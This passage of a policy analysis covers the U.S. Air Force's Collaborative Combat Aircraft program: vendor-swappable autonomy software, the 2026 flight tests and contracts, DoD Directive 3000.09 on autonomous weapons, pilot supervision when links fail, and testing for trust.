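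By August 2025 the Air Force had moved away from White's plan, and Dayton was describing its approach as "mission autonomy sold separately." The new approach was probably better for software that has to change often. But it depends on what Hunter had called "a foundation of government expertise," because the Air Force needs enough good engineers of its own to settle disputes between vendors.

### What the February 2026 flights showed

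On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating A-GRA on both of its CCA prototypes. RTX Collins had put its Sidekick software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI had put Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, both software companies had "started semi-autonomous flight testing."

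That was slightly premature for one of the pairs. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported at the time that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown together, though an Anduril executive promised a flight "very soon." The other pair had flown. According to General Atomics, a person on the ground sent commands directly to the YFQ-42A, which carried them out for more than four hours.

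These pairings were fairly weak evidence that the programs could be swapped, because each had run on only one of the two jets. Two companies can make their products work together without a common standard if they do a lot of custom engineering. The Anduril flight later that month was better evidence, since two companies' programs ran the same tasks on the same aircraft in one sortie.

Sidekick and Hivemind have each flown on both companies' prototypes, according to Open Arsenal. Hivemind has also flown combat air patrol and target engagement maneuvers on a Northrop Grumman test aircraft, the Model 437, before control returned to Northrop's software, Prism.

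Helfrich, the head of the fighter portfolio, said the work "proves that we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor." The flights show that the Air Force can switch from one program to another. But a midair switch requires both programs to be ready beforehand, so the flights don't show how long a new vendor would need to get its software ready. The Air Force could also be tied to one vendor for reasons unrelated to interfaces, for example if only one company has enough trained staff or money to keep its software up to date.

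The flights also don't show which software fights better. The Air Force has not published scores for the two programs that ran the same test cards, and a scripted task is much easier than fighting an opponent who is trying to win. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, but Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, calls combat at longer range "the next step." McMullen's team has begun testing this, with an F-15E and an F-16 working alongside two XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range. However, that test used stand-in aircraft and was mainly meant to measure the pilots' workload and awareness.

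In September the Air Force was preparing to put CCAs and their autonomy software through more demanding tests that autumn in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

### The June 2026 software contracts

When the U.S. Air Force awarded the aircraft production contracts in June 2026, it also gave mission autonomy contracts to six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI. The contracts last six years and require continued A-GRA compliance. Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. That phase should end around December 2026, after which the Air Force will review their progress and make a second round of awards. It plans to name a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027.

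In an unusual arrangement, part of each company's license fee depends on operators' feedback and on how the software performs in combat. The Air Force will pay the full amount only for software that meets operators' needs. This gives vendors a reason to keep improving their software after winning a contract. But because there is no combat performance to measure in peacetime, it could also reward software that operators like over software that would win more fights. The announcement did not include a formula for weighing feedback against combat performance, or the share of the fee that depends on them.

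On 28 July 2026 the Air Force published both architectures through the Open Arsenal portal. A start-up can now study the standards and write software for them before it has a government contract, but publication does not give it an aircraft to test on. The June announcement described no way for a seventh company to join the group. The Air Force has also hired outside companies, including Reliable Robotics, to help refine A-GRA, so vendors will have to keep up with revisions.

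### What a primary provider would mean for swapping

The Air Force's plan to choose a primary provider is compatible with having built a system for changing software, because it was never going to change programs often. A pilot has to know what the drones will do when given an instruction, and a squadron with three kinds of mission autonomy would have to learn how each one behaves. Testers would have to check each one as well. A primary provider would also meet part of White's concern, because one company would answer for the software across the whole fleet.

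Swapping would then be useful mostly as a threat. The Air Force can buy licenses from any of the six companies at any time during the contract, so a primary provider that raises its prices or stops improving its software could lose business. The threat works only if another company has a product ready. After 2027 the winner will have more funding, more flight data and more advice from operators, and the other five could fall behind, much as Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop did after losing the 2024 aircraft awards.

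Software companies have a better chance of staying in the contest than aircraft makers, because they do not need a factory and can develop the same product for other customers and aircraft, as Shield AI has done with Northrop. So choosing a primary provider will probably weaken competition less than the aircraft awards did, especially if the Air Force pays at least one runner-up to keep its software current and flying. The June announcement allows for more licenses but does not commit money to a runner-up.

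The decision is more awkward because Anduril also builds aircraft. If Anduril wins, its jets will carry its own mission autonomy, which is close to the integrated product White described in 2023. General Atomics' jets would presumably carry Anduril's software too, while the two companies compete over how many aircraft each will build. A government-owned interface would help General Atomics by limiting how much it has to reveal to its rival and by letting the Air Force replace the software if the relationship fails. It may not be clear whether the Air Force would replace the software until it first buys a license from a company other than its primary provider.

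## Human control, testing and trust

The Air Force has to decide what a drone may do without human approval, and above all whether it may fire, whichever company becomes the primary software provider. Hunter said almost nothing about that decision in his testimony. His influence is easier to see in testing, where he helped create a unit to learn how pilots and drones would work together and approved extra aircraft for the unit.

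### What Hunter told Congress

Hunter said "autonomy" twice in his oral testimony in April 2023, once while describing the budget and once to explain that work on autonomy would continue through every version of CCA, according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Air Force Modernization* (2023). Nobody at the hearing said "human," and only two generals said "lethal," neither about drones. Nobody said "autonomy" at the May 2024 hearing, and Lt. Gen. Adrian Spain said "humans" once, while discussing training for people in cockpits.

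The senators did not press Hunter on the subject. Cotton came closest in 2023, when he asked how crewed aircraft would control the drones. Hunter treated this as a matter of engineering and coordination, including which aircraft a CCA would work with and how they would share command and control. He left the operational detail to Lt. Gen. Clinton Hinote, who was responsible for requirements. Hinote said the Air Force had a good plan but had not "totally figured out" how crewed and uncrewed aircraft would work as a team.

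Hunter may have said little about human control because other officials wrote the requirements and set the rules on weapons. But an acquisition chief still affects human control through the design of the aircraft and its software, which determines what the pilot can see, how quickly the pilot can call off an attack, and what the drone does when it loses contact. Hunter's oral testimony does not show what he wanted on any of these points.

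Kendall was more forthcoming than Hunter. In May 2024, six days before Hunter's second hearing, Kendall rode in a modified F-16 flown by AI software. He told the Associated Press afterward that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons, but that people would always oversee its use of them. The flight did not come up at Hunter's hearing, and Kendall's comments do not establish Hunter's view.

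### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

People who debate these weapons usually distinguish between a human "in the loop," who must approve an action, and a human "on the loop," who supervises and can stop it. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 makes a slightly different distinction. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, near the end of Hunter's first year.

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person does not have to approve every shot. A commander might instead exercise judgment hours earlier, by deciding where a weapon may operate and what it may attack.

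The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. A drone that chooses its own targets still counts as autonomous with a human "on the loop," meaning that a person is watching and can stop it.

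A CCA would still be a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot chose the enemy aircraft for it to attack, even if software then tracked that aircraft, chose the approach and timed the shot. If the pilot instead told the drone to patrol an area and attack any hostile aircraft it found, the software might be selecting the targets, depending on how narrowly the pilot had defined the group to attack.

Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Hunter, as an assistant secretary of the Air Force, could not have approved such a weapon alone.

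The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt, including ones that protect uncrewed vehicles. That exemption might cover a CCA defending itself, but probably not one sent to hunt enemy fighters.

The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or get further instructions. This is a meaningful safeguard, but the directive's use of "appropriate" is flexible. It lets the Pentagon treat a ship's last-second missile defense differently from a planned bombing raid, but it could also justify quite limited supervision in a fast air battle.

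### How pilots would supervise the drones

*Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a 2026 set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, describes the aircraft as "battle managed" in teams rather than "flown." The person responsible for a CCA gives it "intent-based commands" and monitors what it does, whereas the operator of an older remotely piloted aircraft controls it directly.

Responsibility for the drone would also move from person to person. According to the slides, maintenance crews would launch it, and air traffic controllers or monitored autonomy would handle it around the airfield. Several kinds of aircraft could direct it during the mission, while command centers tracked the whole force. The slides do not specify who would approve a shot or whether each one would need approval.

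The people controlling CCAs might not be in fighters. In 2024 Sen. Gary Peters asked about using KC-46 tankers to relay communications and manage future CCAs, an idea the Air Force was exploring. Spain replied that battle management could eventually be done from "any platform." Hunter said a recent exercise had shown that fairly cheap radio upgrades to tankers were worth the money. The Air Force and Navy also wanted to be able to control each other's drones, and Hunter told senators in 2023 that shared reference architectures would make this easier.

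This flexibility is useful in a war because a drone could keep operating under another controller if the first ran out of fuel or was shot down. But each transfer could cause confusion. The new controller needs to know what the last one authorized, and the drone must be able to determine whose orders take precedence. Hunter's architectures can carry the necessary messages, but the Air Force still has to write the rules on authority.

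### What happens when the link fails

Critics of autonomous weapons doubt that people could maintain this kind of supervision in combat. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of human control if the supervision is too limited, and called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed somewhat narrower binding rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, they would limit the targets, area and duration of use, and require enough supervision for a person to intervene in time.

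The objection raises practical problems for CCA. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot cannot stop the drone. Even with a working link, the pilot may have only a few seconds to understand what the software is doing if the drone and its target are closing at high speed. A person who approves every recommendation because there is no time to check it is only nominally in the loop.

The Air Force expected its communications to come under attack. Hinote told senators in 2023 that China would try to slow communication between American forces. At a hearing a year later, Cotton asked Hunter when the service would have a resilient network connecting its fighters and drones. Hunter expected the first increment at "the level of a network capability" in about 2027, and said it would take "another few years" to support entire missions anywhere in the world, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee.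 He also expected operational CCA units in the late 2020s, so the first drones could arrive before the full network.

A nearby fighter may still be able to control the drones over a short-range link that is harder to jam. The Air Force can also program a drone that loses contact to go home, or to finish only the attack a pilot has already ordered. These precautions are sensible, but if every CCA stopped fighting when it lost its link, an enemy could defeat the fleet by jamming it. Defenders of greater autonomy also argue that an opponent whose drones did not wait for permission would shoot first.

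The case for binding limits is therefore strongest on how much supervision is enough, where the directive is vaguest. The case against all autonomous attacks is weaker, because a battle over open sea may involve few civilians and an enemy fighter is plainly a military target. Ground strikes, which the Air Force also has in mind for CCA, would be much harder to justify without close supervision.

Some people think the Air Force should rely far more on drones. In November 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that drones had made crewed fighters obsolete and that such fighters would only get pilots killed. The argument has some force, because pilots are expensive to train and hard to replace, and protecting them adds cost and limits what the aircraft can do.

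Hunter disagreed, telling senators in 2023 that crewed fighters "remain the core" of the Air Force's combat power, along with bombers. In 2024 he defended a request for significant funds for a new crewed fighter. Cotton, by contrast, worried that the service was not buying enough aircraft quickly enough. Sen. Mark Kelly pointed out that the 2025 budget would retire 190 fighters and attack aircraft and buy only 60, with the Air Force betting on programs such as CCA to make up the difference.

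Musk's proposal would also make the drones harder to supervise. Without crewed fighters nearby, they would need either long-distance links, which are easier to disrupt, or permission to do more on their own. This is one of the better arguments for keeping pilots close to the fight, as Hunter's mixed force would, although he did not make it in those terms at either hearing.

### Finding out what the drones can do

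Before he took office, Hunter told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that more investment in testing "may soon be required" for AI and autonomous systems. He called rigorous, independent testing one of the Pentagon's "most critical capabilities" and said testers could signal when to abandon a failing program. The committee also asked when, if ever, the Air Force should buy weapons that had not yet proved effective in tests. Hunter named no such circumstances but did not rule them out.

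In 2023 Hunter told senators that limited test capacity, the shortage he anticipated, was slowing some modernization work, including work on the B-52 bomber. He did not say it was delaying CCA, which had no prototype to test.

Hunter's main answer for CCA was a separate unit of operators who could experiment before the production aircraft arrived. In April 2023 he announced that the Air Force was setting up the unit, which became the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The unit would begin with existing aircraft and work with allies. Hunter said the Australian drone he had mentioned to Cotton would not quite meet American requirements but was "a very good proxy" for working out how to use CCA.

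A test pilot typically checks whether an aircraft meets its specifications, but the Experimental Operations Unit has to answer questions that specifications may not cover, such as how many drones a busy pilot can manage and which instructions the software misinterprets. Lt. Gen. David Harris, Hinote's successor, told senators in 2024 that flying close to uncrewed aircraft would take some learning. He expected the unit's findings to become part of pilot training.

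Hunter added that pilots might never see the drones they were directing, which could be beyond visual range. He wanted CCAs represented in the military's joint simulator, and the unit was to work out how to train and fight with them. Simulation saves money and lets pilots practice dangerous situations. But it can give them misplaced confidence if the simulated software behaves better than the real software, so the unit needed aircraft of its own.

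Funding was an early obstacle. In April 2023, Hunter warned Congress against a continuing resolution, a stopgap budget that generally prevents agencies from starting new programs. In March 2024, he testified that a budget impasse had delayed the unit. That November, he approved additional Anduril and General Atomics prototypes for the unit, as Defense One and Losey reported at the time.

This was probably the most useful thing Hunter did for trust in the aircraft. It gave the people who would have to rely on the drones a chance to find their faults without having to compete with the test program for every flight. When Kelly asked in 2024 whether the Air Force might retire too many older aircraft and then find that CCA did not work as well as it had hoped, Hunter said he had "very high confidence" in CCA. He also conceded that the service had yet to learn "what exactly they can and cannot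 do."

### Flights, a mishap and weapons

The first prototype flew in August 2025, only ten months before the Air Force awarded production contracts. The 2026 slides describe the schedule as "sacred" and concurrency (developing, testing and producing an aircraft at the same time) as "expected." Concurrency can save years, but if a test reveals a serious fault, the service may have to repair aircraft it has already bought. The risk is probably lower for mission autonomy, because software is usually easier to fix than an airframe.

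According to the U.S. Air Force slides, operators have held exercises with the prototypes, and their comments from laboratory and flight tests are shaping tactics. In the February 2026 flights, mission autonomy carried out scripted tasks or commands from a person on the ground. Singsit reported that in October 2026 an F-22 in flight directed a YFQ-44A.

When the Air Force called the February flights "semi-autonomous," it was describing how the aircraft flew. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons depends instead on who selects the target, and a drone that flies itself very well can still be bad at telling enemies from friends.

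The slides also contain the line "Continued despite mishap!" under the heading of operational experimentation. They do not identify the aircraft or give the date, the cause or any change that followed. Continuing after an accident can be reasonable when flight testing is billed as "risk tolerant" and no pilot is on board, but whether it was reasonable here depends on the cause. A broken part would be little evidence about the autonomy, while a software error could affect every aircraft running the same code.

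The slides list no weapons tests among the program's achievements. Releasing a missile safely would be a necessary step but would mainly test the aircraft and its equipment. A harder test of trust would give the software several possible targets, some friendly, and cut the link to the pilot partway through the attack.
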